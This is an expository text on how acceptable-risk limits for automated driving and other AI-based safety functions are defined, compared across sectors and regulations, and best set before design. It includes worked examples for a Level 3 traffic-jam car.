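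A rate can be tiny for one driver and still produce accidents across a fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?*, a preview of a 2025 conference talk, gives the example of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. If 100,000 cars each use a function for 1,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is

10⁻⁹ × 100,000 × 1,000 = 0.1

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. With a million cars the expected number is one and the chance rises to 63%.

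ENFLI instead requires a critical event to be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the life of a realistic fleet. Lowering the chance of an event in the fleet above to 1% would require a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Stellet, Ebel and Müller proposed ENFLI in 2023, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no other alternative to the four principles in ISO 21448. Fraunhofer IKS's agenda for the 2025 conference lists a talk by Ebel, of Bosch, on deriving such criteria for AI-based driver assistance.

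The method preferably counts violations of *safety goals*, which is ISO 26262's term for top-level requirements such as not braking hard without a reason, and not accidents or injuries. These violations differ in how dangerous they are, so engineers weight each one by the share of cases in which it would be as critical as a worst-case malfunction. The simplest weights come from the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. A violation of an ASIL D goal counts fully, and each step down divides the weight by ten. Suppose engineers expect 0.02 violations of an ASIL D goal over the life of the fleet, 0.5 of an ASIL C goal and 10 of an ASIL B goal. The weighted total is

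0.02 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.17

or a chance of about 16% of at least one event as serious as a worst-case malfunction.

More than half of that total comes from the ASIL B goal. If an expert judged only one in 1,000 of its violations critical, instead of one in 100, the total would fall to 0.08. Experts often have good reason to adjust the weights, because ASILs reflect the worst case while ENFLI requires an average, and because two goals with the same ASIL can lead to injuries at very different rates. Fraunhofer concedes that the method may be unusable where experts cannot make a reasonable judgement. That could easily happen with a new kind of learned component, because nobody has field experience with it.

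ENFLI can also reject a system that would save people. On the running example's figures, human drivers would severely injure or kill 15 people over the 100 million hours that the fleet above drives. Cars at the boundary of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would severely injure or kill five. Five is not "effectively no incidents", so ENFLI would reject the car, even though keeping it off the market would mean ten more victims. A model that sells ten times as well also needs a rate ten times lower, so buyers of a rare model may face a higher risk per hour.

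Fraunhofer responds that the older principles are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature, safety-critical systems already in cars. People who are used to such systems may not accept a new one that predictably hurts a few customers. This argument is more persuasive for driver assistance than for Level 3 cars. With driver assistance, a person is still driving, and a wrong intervention creates a danger they would not otherwise have faced. A Level 3 car takes over the driving, and the injuries it causes replace injuries that the driver would have caused.

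### What an average can hide

Suppose that of the 150 people human drivers severely injure or kill per billion hours, two are on foot, such as drivers who have left a stranded vehicle. An automated car severely injures or kills 45 people in the same number of hours, ten of them on foot. It stays below the limit of 50 and prevents 105 severe or fatal injuries, but it makes the traffic jam five times as dangerous for people on foot.

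Koopman and Widen call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept an increase in harm to any recognisable group, particularly a vulnerable one. A 2020 European Commission expert report likewise recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Burton gives the example of a car on the motorway that is more likely to misclassify construction workers. Workers are absent from most kilometres of motorway, so such collisions would hardly affect the average, but he doubts that courts or society would tolerate them.

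How the car causes harm also matters. In another hypothetical case, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Courts do not accept forty years of good driving as an excuse for running a red light. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want carmakers to minimize negligent driving by the computer as a separate condition, regardless of how safe the cars are on average.

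Counting only the crashes for which a car is legally at fault is not enough either. Automated cars that often brake for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as other cars, with the driver behind at fault every time. Koopman and Widen would require a car to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes in total. The running example's boundary excludes collisions that others cause and the car cannot prevent, which is defensible if the figures for human drivers exclude them too. Otherwise, the car gets credit for an improvement that comes only from counting fewer kinds of collisions.

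Supporters of the average reply that waiting also harms people. Kalra and Groves argue against holding back good systems until they are perfect, and Junietz and colleagues think that a delay could lead to many deaths. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the fleet. If 100,000 cars each spend 100 hours a year in traffic jams, human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries a year in those jams, and a system at the boundary causes 0.5. Delaying the system for a year to fix a danger to pedestrians would therefore result in about one additional injury of this kind. With a fleet a hundred times larger, it would result in about a hundred, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

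Protecting every group also has drawbacks. Koopman and Widen discuss a rule that forbids a car from swerving away from a tree if it would then run over a pedestrian, even when swerving would probably save several occupants. They accept that this arguably limits the total benefit. Small numbers also make groups hard to compare. If ten deaths per billion hours are divided among five groups, each has about two, and with so few cases one group will often look worse off by chance alone. A separate limit makes sense for a few groups chosen in advance, such as pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles, but it would mean little for dozens of groups.

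The car industry cannot easily dismiss the objection. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that companies advertise automated cars as never drunk and never distracted. This advertising relies on the idea that certain patterns of harm are unacceptable in themselves, and the same standard applies when the pattern is a computer failing to yield to pedestrians.

The average can remain one condition among several. Burton proposes that the main safety claim should describe good driving, such as anticipating danger and obeying the law, with statistics as supporting evidence. A car could be required to meet both that description and a numerical limit.

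### The same car under each principle

Salem and colleagues point out that it is hard to compare a system's risk with acceptance criteria because the criteria come in different forms, including deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a general positive balance. The table converts the principles to deaths per hour, assuming 100 hours of use a year for the limits that apply to one person. The last column covers the fleet of 100,000 cars with 1,000 hours each.

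| Principle | Benchmark | Deaths allowed per hour | Expected deaths in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper bound | Risk of dying on the roads | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| MEM | One twentieth of ten-year-olds' death rate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 |
| GAMAB | Human drivers in traffic jams | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Positive risk balance, factor of 3 | Human drivers in traffic jams | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 |
| ALARP, lower bound | Chance of a lightning strike | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
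| ENFLI, 1% chance of a death | No event in the whole fleet | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |

The ENFLI figure is only a rough equivalent, because the method normally counts weighted violations rather than deaths. MEM, GAMAB and the positive risk balance lie within a factor of eight of one another. Junietz and colleagues similarly found that the railway principles gave comparable results for German motorways, though the range of possible limits remained broad. The order in the table depends on the assumptions. For the chauffeur with 1,000 hours a year, MEM becomes stricter than the positive risk balance, and a fleet ten times larger would lower the ENFLI limit tenfold. If better assistance systems made human drivers safer, the limits for GAMAB and the positive risk balance would fall too.

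For a Level 3 car, a positive risk balance is the most natural way to set the ceiling, because a driver who doesn't use the system will drive manually through the same traffic jam. This approach combines well with ALARP. A car that meets the ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour would still need the €500,000 software change, because the change costs a fifth of the value placed on preventing those injuries.

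## Who sets the boundary, and what laws and standards require

The ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour affects people who had no part in choosing it, such as the van driver behind the car. Whether they have reason to accept it depends partly on who chose the figure and who checks that the car meets it.

### Three roles

Three tasks have to be assigned: setting the limit, claiming that the system meets it, and accepting the risk that remains. Suppose a transport authority sets the limits for the traffic-jam car. The manufacturer then claims, with evidence, that the car stays below them. The official who signs the approval accepts the remaining risk on behalf of everybody on the motorway, including the van driver, who is not consulted. The buyer also accepts some of that risk by switching the system on.

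One company can fill all three roles, but then it can easily loosen the limit when a system fails to meet it. If its engineers estimate 7 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, the company can raise its limit to 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the executive responsible for the launch date can accept the added risk. This is much harder if an outside authority has already published a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

### How six sectors fill the roles

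| Sector | Who fixes the limit | Who claims to meet it | Who accepts what remains | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Aviation authorities | Aircraft manufacturer | Authority that certifies the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition |
| Rail (EU) | EU law for some technical failures, otherwise the company making the change | That company, with an independent assessor | That company and the authorising body | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, depending on severity |
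| Medical devices | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Regulator or approved assessor, then doctor and patient | None |
| Machinery (EU) | Manufacturer, guided by standards | Manufacturer | Employer who puts the machine to use | None for harm, but failure rates for graded safety functions |
| Defence (US) | Defence department, through a risk matrix | Development programme | A named official, more senior for higher risks | Probability categories |
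| Road vehicles | Mostly the manufacturer | Manufacturer | Approval authority in Europe; no approval before sale in the US | An indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in EU rules for fully automated vehicles |

The aviation figure comes from accident records. When authorities wrote their guidance for large aeroplanes, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour for all systems together. The authorities assumed an aircraft had about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, and they allowed each one a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

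Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets such a target from the failure rates of its parts and the number of backups. This doesn't work for software, because a programming error produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs arrive, and identical backup computers will all produce it too. Testing doesn't help much either, since showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers must therefore develop software more rigorously when its failure would be more severe. DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires the strictest reviews and tests for code whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

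*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), citing a 2011 paper, reports no recorded commercial crash caused by a failure of software developed and certified under this standard. This narrow claim doesn't cover crashes in which the software met a dangerous specification, as the flight control software did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The standard fits learned components badly because reviewers can't trace their parameters back to written requirements.

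EU railway law has similar targets. The target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a technical system's failure could directly cause an accident with many victims, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would affect only a few people. Like the aviation figure, these targets limit failures of a function rather than deaths.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. A single limit for all devices would be hard to defend, because a patient with a lethal tumour may accept a risk that would be unreasonable in a routine check-up. The National Academies note that doctors commonly use machine-learned imaging tools as advice and remain responsible for the patient's safety. The doctor accepts part of the risk, perhaps without knowing how often the tool misses a tumour.

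American defence practice is the most explicit about risk acceptance. Under the standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers place each hazard in a matrix of severity and probability. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the top acquisition official of the service concerned can accept a high one, and representatives of the future users must agree. The matrix is the weak point, because acceptance means little if nobody knows which probability category a learned component belongs in. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reported that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. A 2021 draft revision had called the standard "woefully lacking" in this area.

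The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated driving let the manufacturer set the criteria for acceptable risk but give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, based on accident data for general road traffic. The rules don't cover Level 3 cars, and the figure would be too lenient for one, since it is 30 times the fatality limit in the running example and ten times the death rate assumed for human drivers in traffic jams.

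When the regulator gets involved also matters. According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety agency NHTSA more often comes in near the end. By then the company has already built the car to its own risk limit. The Academies' committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of authorities investigating after accidents. British enforcing authorities already expect such a demonstration where necessary, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, an engineering institution. However, the same guidance finds no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI.

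### What current rules require of AI systems

Article 9 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires that a high-risk system's residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but the Act doesn't set an acceptable level. Developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those they can't eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system.

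The article doesn't say who makes this judgment. In practice it is the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, because the provider runs the risk management process. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that providers largely certify themselves. However, a provider can't rely on an accuracy score alone, because the Act's definition of risk includes the severity of harm. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

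It is also unclear how much weight cost carries under Article 9. In the ALARP example, the engineers could leave out an extra sensor because it would have cost €8 million per injury prevented. A literal reading of the article could still require the sensor because it is technically feasible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and argued for amendments to add reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead uses ALARP and the principle of proportionality to interpret the Act's "acceptable residual risk". If courts take that view, the engineers could leave out the sensor.

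None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then can remain there until their design changes significantly. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Any numerical thresholds would also appear in those standards. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU product laws state general objectives and leave tests and threshold values to standards.

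Even after August 2028, Article 9 will not apply directly to the traffic-jam car. Cars, trains and aircraft fall under the sector laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which will incorporate corresponding requirements later. Medical devices fall under Section A, so Article 9 will apply to them directly, although the Commission can limit its application where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

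#### Machinery

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B. The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires manufacturers to consider a machine's foreseeable risks, including those from embedded AI, but it sets no level of acceptable risk. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 9, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

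For about a year and a half, a learned detector that stops a circular saw when a hand comes too close will fall only under the general safety requirements. There are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from a French occupational safety body. Until there are, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. Wolny and colleagues identify a deeper problem that the amendment doesn't fix, which is that neither law explains why a machine that meets all its requirements would be safe.

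#### Aviation and road traffic

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It expects applicants to carry out a safety assessment and adds "learning assurance", objectives for data and training. The guidance sets no separate risk level for AI, so the existing aviation targets still apply. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

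The UN rules on automated driving require a level of safety but do not express it as an injury rate. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, uses a careful human driver as its standard, and the 2026 rules require "no unreasonable risk". Manufacturers have to work out a number themselves under either standard.

#### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how developers might use AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements and can't bind anyone to a level of risk. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

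Wolny and colleagues note that the group that maintains IEC 61508 leads the work on both AI documents. Under IEC 61508, developers start from a tolerable risk, work out how much a safety function must reduce the actual risk, and derive a target failure rate. The standard does not set the tolerable risk, so a developer who applies the AI documents within this framework still needs an authority or a company to say how many injuries are acceptable.

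### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl argue that none of the main AI frameworks in Europe, China or the United States specifies acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical method for checking it. To close this gap, they propose separating the choice of a limit from the test of whether a system meets it.

In the first stage, a competent authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which describes the variations the model must tolerate, such as a certain amount of sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, through which society implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want the authority to publish both parameters and its reasons for them before anyone tests the model.

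The second stage uses two existing statistical tools. RoMA tests a model around a single input, such as one photograph of a pedestrian:

1. It creates many randomly altered copies of the photograph, all within ε.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the highest confidence that the model assigns to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
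4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random alteration is to push a wrong answer over a threshold.

The other tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of photographs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error, calculated using Hoeffding's inequality, to get an upper bound on the failure probability. The model passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

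The method requires only the model's outputs, including its confidence scores, so a regulator could test a model without seeing its code or parameters. Anyone can confirm or refute the certificate by repeating the test with the same δ and ε, which isn't possible with process documents. The tester can also repeat the test after a software update.

### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system that recognises pedestrians and triggers the brakes. They take δ = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour from aviation and divide it among three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. For each disturbance i, they multiply the probability of failure by a weight ω for how often the disturbance occurs, and the total must stay within the limit:

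ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

The developer would then sample correctly classified pedestrian images, apply the disturbances, run gRoMA and compare the result with 10⁻⁹. If the model failed, the developer could see which disturbance caused the failure and retrain the model to handle it. Levy and Perl call the case a proof of concept, but they report no model, number of images or measured failure probability, so it illustrates the certification process without showing that any detector could be certified.

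The limit is a rate per hour, but the test result compared with it is a probability of misclassification per altered image. Levy and Perl give electronic noise a weight of 1 because it is always present, so its probability per image counts directly against the hourly limit. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every image contained a pedestrian, an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow about one error in 9,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours.

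Even a correct conversion would give a rate of errors, not a rate of harm. Suppose somebody steps in front of the car once in 10,000 hours, and the detector misclassifies one altered image in 1,000. If a scratch on the lens spoils every image of the same person, the car misses one person in 1,000, or one in 10 million hours. With the same test result, the car brakes too late only about once in 10 billion hours if errors in successive images are independent and it takes two in a row to delay the brakes dangerously. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the car's speed and on whether a second sensor can trigger the brakes.

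gRoMA tests only images that the model classified correctly before the disturbance, so a detector that misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear conditions could still earn a perfect score on the other 950. The case also covers only the category "pedestrian detected", so it doesn't measure how often the car brakes for a person who isn't there, as the van did when its passenger broke a leg.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found a similar problem when they reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, many of them for language models. In 79% of them, the main or only measure was the share of tests with a certain outcome, such as passing or failing. In one of their examples, a language model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on the second group. When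 Yu and colleagues accounted for how common each kind of request is in real conversations, the difference was about sixfold, though this figure still leaves out severity.

The statistical method is also poorly suited to a limit as low as 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million images a second.

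RoMA needs fewer altered copies of each image because it extrapolates from a normal curve. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples are too few to show whether the curve still fits there. In one check on a text model, RoMA's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points, an error small enough for many purposes but more than a million times as large as 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside ε.

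The first stage is the more valuable half of the proposal because it requires someone to state a limit before testing. The second stage could provide evidence about one component if the target were much less extreme. To set that target, an authority would have to limit injuries caused by the whole car, and engineers would have to work out the highest misclassification rate the detector could have without the car exceeding that limit.

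### Public limits and developers' limits

Levy and Perl argue that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose the limit. The case for a public limit is strong when the people at risk are not customers. The van driver, unlike the buyer, can't decline the traffic-jam system. A company also gains sales from a looser limit, while other road users bear part of the added risk.

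Public limits also prevent manufacturers from describing very different risks in the same words. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100,000 cars that drive themselves for 100 hours a year, and both promise "no unreasonable risk". One uses the fatal limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which allows one death every thirty years across its cars, while the other uses the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour, which allows one every year. Without a public limit, buyers and other road users have no easy way to tell the two apart.

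Developers can reply that they know the system and its conditions better than any authority does. A single national figure would be too strict for some roads and too lenient for others, and it could take years to change. Once a car met the figure, the company would have less reason to make a cheap improvement. Officials may be tempted to choose an unrealistically low number because nobody wants to sign a document that permits deaths. In the ENFLI example, a demand for practically no incidents kept off the road a car that would have spared ten people severe or fatal injuries.

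For new uses of AI, the limit is harder to set, whoever sets it. Levy and Perl concede that some tasks, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive a limit and no consensus about what is acceptable. They see this as a reason for public deliberation. A developer could equally see it as a reason to start with a small, closely monitored fleet and set the limit later, but the first people exposed would then be taking a risk that nobody had agreed to.

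Many of the developers' objections are to a fixed number, not to public control. An authority could fix the principle, the safety factor and the accident data, and let the limit depend on the operational design domain. A car that did not drive in rain would then get a stricter limit than one that drove in all weather. The manufacturer could choose a stricter limit still, and ALARP would still require cheap improvements even when the risk was already below the limit. The authority would need reliable figures on how many hours people spend in traffic jams and how many people are hurt in them, and it should publish these figures so that others can check the calculation.

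## The argument for declaring the boundary before design

Whoever chooses the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour could do so at the start of the project, partway through, or once the finished car is ready for approval. The argument for doing it at the start has five premises:

1. Engineers cannot reduce risk to zero, so they need a rule for when to stop.
2. The strictness of a safety requirement is the gap between the risk without safeguards and the risk that somebody allows.
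3. The architecture, sensors and training data depend on that strictness, and they are expensive to change later.
4. A test needs a pass mark.
5. A pass mark that people choose after seeing the results tends to fit the results.

### Stopping rules and strictness

A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this example to explain why developers, users and regulators have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop. Engineers estimate the risk, compare it with criteria chosen during planning, and, if it is too high, reduce it and estimate it again. Without those criteria, they could not tell when the risk was low enough to stop.

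Because zero risk is impossible, some risk will remain when engineers stop working to reduce it. This doesn't prove that they need a limit on injuries per hour. Projects without one still end when the money runs out or the launch date arrives, and engineers can also use ALARP to decide when to stop, based on the cost of the next improvement. But reaching a limit on injuries is a better reason to stop than running out of money.

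How strict the safeguards must be depends, almost by definition, on the limit. If a car without safeguards would injure a hundred times as many people as the limit allows, the safeguards have to prevent 99 of every 100 injuries. If it would injure only twice as many, preventing half is enough.

The acceptance criterion also lets engineers set minor hazards aside. For a situation that arises suddenly and passes quickly, Werling and colleagues assume that the car behaves hazardously every time. If the resulting injury rate is still a small fraction of the criterion, they accept the risk and write no requirement. Without a criterion, a team can't make this comparison and may work for months on a hazard that adds little risk.

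Software complicates this reasoning, as it does in aviation. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to measuring software with techniques designed for random hardware failures, because those techniques do little to uncover the design flaws that make software fail. The limit still affects the software through the choice of development methods.

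### Decisions that are expensive to reverse

Making a system a thousand times more reliable usually takes a different kind of engineering, and trying harder with everyday methods is not enough. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw this conclusion from long experience with critical systems. When engineers can't understand a learned component in detail, they may need a *guard*, a simpler and thoroughly checked component that monitors its behaviour while the system runs. They may also need a second component that another team develops independently.

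In the traffic-jam car, an independent second channel could need its own sensor, wiring and computer. If the engineers learn of the strict limit only after production has started, they can't add a lidar through a software update.

Training data also takes time to collect. The National Academies describe how designers train a component on increasing amounts of data and plot its accuracy as a *learning curve*. The designers then choose an accuracy target and use the curve to estimate how much data it requires. If, for example, the error rate fell tenfold whenever the data grew a hundredfold, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians after training on 100,000 labeled images would need 10 million images to miss only 0.1%.

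The committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. Only a team that knows its limit on residual risk can tell whether it needs another 9.9 million images or a second sensor, and it can then compare their costs.

Late safeguards also tend to be weaker. Ziosi and colleagues explain the order of preference in ISO/IEC's safety guide, which begins with inherently safe design, continues with guards and protective devices, and ends with information for users. Safety built into the design is likely to last, whereas protective devices can fail and users may ignore warnings.

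Engineers can, however, lower the traffic-jam system's top speed from 60 to 40 km/h in software, even in cars already on the road, which would make collisions less severe. They can also retrain a detector after release. A lower speed cap makes the product less useful, which matters for a system that already works in few situations. The case for an early limit is therefore strongest for sensors and computers, and weaker for anything an update can change.

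### The pass mark and the result

Engineers often learn a lot from tests that have no pass mark, such as a learning curve, where the team measures first and sets the accuracy target afterwards. But a test that decides whether the car may go on sale needs a validation target, and engineers can't derive one without a risk limit. The limit also affects the length of the test. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of severe or fatal injuries is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 60 million hours without such an injury, compared with 20 million for the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

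Suppose a company has declared no limit and its finished car has an estimated rate of 7 × 10⁻⁸. Someone then proposes that the car should be twice as safe as a human driver. This gives a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the car passes. It would fail if the factor were 3, but nobody can prove that 3 is right, because choosing the factor is a value judgement. The company could also change the accident data it uses or the collisions it counts. Several of these choices may be defensible on their own, but people who already know the result can pick the ones that let the car pass.

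Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence in a system. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety argument becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. These are expert judgements, not measurements of how often companies fit limits to results, but companies have a clear incentive to do so when a launch depends on the outcome.

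Declaring a limit early doesn't make it strict. A company that expects its car to reach 7 × 10⁻⁸ can declare a limit of 10⁻⁷ on the first day. The remedy is for someone outside the company to set the limit.

### Hazards that nobody has found yet

One objection is that people can't sensibly limit harm before they know how the system might cause it. Hazard analysis is also never finished. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can claim to find every hazard, even for a system as restricted as theirs. Safeguards can add hazards too. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay then have to analyse how that system could fail.

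A limit on total injuries largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what causes them. The declaration for the traffic-jam system covers injuries that the car causes in ways its designers never considered.

Declaring the boundary before design works less well for unforeseen kinds of harm. In a German traffic jam, drivers have to leave a gap between lanes for emergency vehicles. If an automated car stays in the middle of its lane, it may delay an ambulance, and a patient further ahead may die. An analyst who counts only collisions will miss that death. Once engineers discover this hazard, they need to add a limit or requirement that the original declaration lacked.

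A declared limit is also no substitute for finding hazards, because it cannot protect people from a danger that the analysis has not properly addressed. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ was decades old when the Boeing 737 MAX crashed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the aircraft's engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow.

### Safety measures that nobody has invented yet

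ALARP poses a different difficulty, because its cost comparison has to wait for a design.

Engineers can still declare in advance how they will judge safety measures. The company in the earlier ALARP example accepted costs of up to €3 million per injury prevented, three times the value it placed on preventing one. If it had chosen that value after receiving a supplier's quote, it could have rejected a measure costing €2 million per injury prevented by lowering the value to €500,000, which would have reduced the maximum acceptable cost to €1.5 million. Engineers therefore need to set this rule before design for the same reason they need to set the limit then, even though the rule's result will depend on the design.

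### A limit that changes with the domain

The earlier example of excluding rain showed that narrowing the operational design domain can tighten a limit based on human driving. Engineers may not discover that they need to narrow the domain until after they have declared the limit.

Suppose engineers estimate that the traffic-jam system causes 70 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, above the limit of 50. They find that 42 of the 70 happen at night, so they restrict the system to daytime. If night accounts for 30% of the hours, the remaining 28 injuries occur in 700 million hours. That is 40 per billion hours, so the system now seems to meet the limit.

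However, if half of the 150 injuries that human drivers cause also happen at night, the human rate in daytime is 75 in 700 million hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing by the safety factor of 3 gives a new limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the car still fails. Its risk per hour has fallen by more than 40%, but part of that improvement comes from driving in daytime, when human drivers are safer too.

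The number can't stay fixed in such a case, but the method of calculating it can if the declaration requires a recalculation whenever the domain changes. Engineers could still choose a domain where human drivers do particularly badly, so someone should review that choice too.

### Constraints on behaviour

Some safety engineers would begin with how a system is controlled rather than with an injury rate. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about Nancy Leveson's book of the same name, explains how she treats safety as a property of an entire system, including its managers and regulators. Controllers at each level, whether people, organisations or machines, apply constraints that keep the process below them safe. A controller must be able to observe the process, understand it, decide what to do and act, and an analyst looks for weaknesses in each of these abilities. In the traffic jam,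 such weaknesses include a rain sensor that misses drizzle and an approval authority with too few staff to read the manufacturer's reports.

Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Engineers can design for this rule and test against it without knowing how many people are injured in lane changes. If the car breaks the rule, they also know what went wrong, which they would not learn from an injury rate.

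This objection affects the form of the boundary more than its timing, since engineers also need constraints before they design the system. Someone also had to decide that 2 m/s² was acceptable and 3 m/s² was not. And if a learned component detects the other road users, the car will sometimes break the rule, so someone must still decide how often that is acceptable. A declaration can include both constraints for the situations engineers foresee and a limit on the overall injury rate.

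### Revising the boundary openly

Hazards, safety measures and the domain all change during a project, so the limit should be open to revision. Ziosi and colleagues find a tension in existing frameworks, many of which treat setting objectives as an early planning task but also recommend revising them continually.

A company could reasonably declare the boundary first and revise it later under rules recorded at the same time. The rules would specify who may change the boundary, preferably someone outside the development team, and which reasons count. Corrected accident statistics, a different domain or a newly discovered harm would be good reasons, but a failed test would not. The company would keep the old boundary on record next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change, so that a regulator could see whether the company had changed it shortly after bad news.

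A valid reason to raise the limit can still be suspect if it is found after the system has failed. Police records often miss slight injuries. If a hospital survey showed that human drivers caused 1,500 slight injuries per billion hours instead of 750, the system's limit for light or worse injuries would rise from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The correction would be legitimate, but a team that looks for unrecorded injuries caused by human drivers only after its own car has failed will find only errors that raise the limit. The company could prevent this by reviewing the statistics on fixed dates and assigning the review to someone who has not seen the test results.

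With such rules, the boundary is less firm but still useful. Engineers can choose sensors to meet the current limit and add a margin if they expect it to become stricter.

### Where standards place the step

Published processes differ on when to set the limit:

| Process | What comes before the limit | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|
| BMW's framework, from Werling and colleagues | Nothing: the domain and intended behaviour belong to the same step | Product definition |
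| General risk management, from Ziosi and colleagues | Scope and objectives | Planning, before the search for risks |
| ISO 21448, from Betschinske and colleagues | Specification and design, then hazard identification | After the evaluation of hazards |
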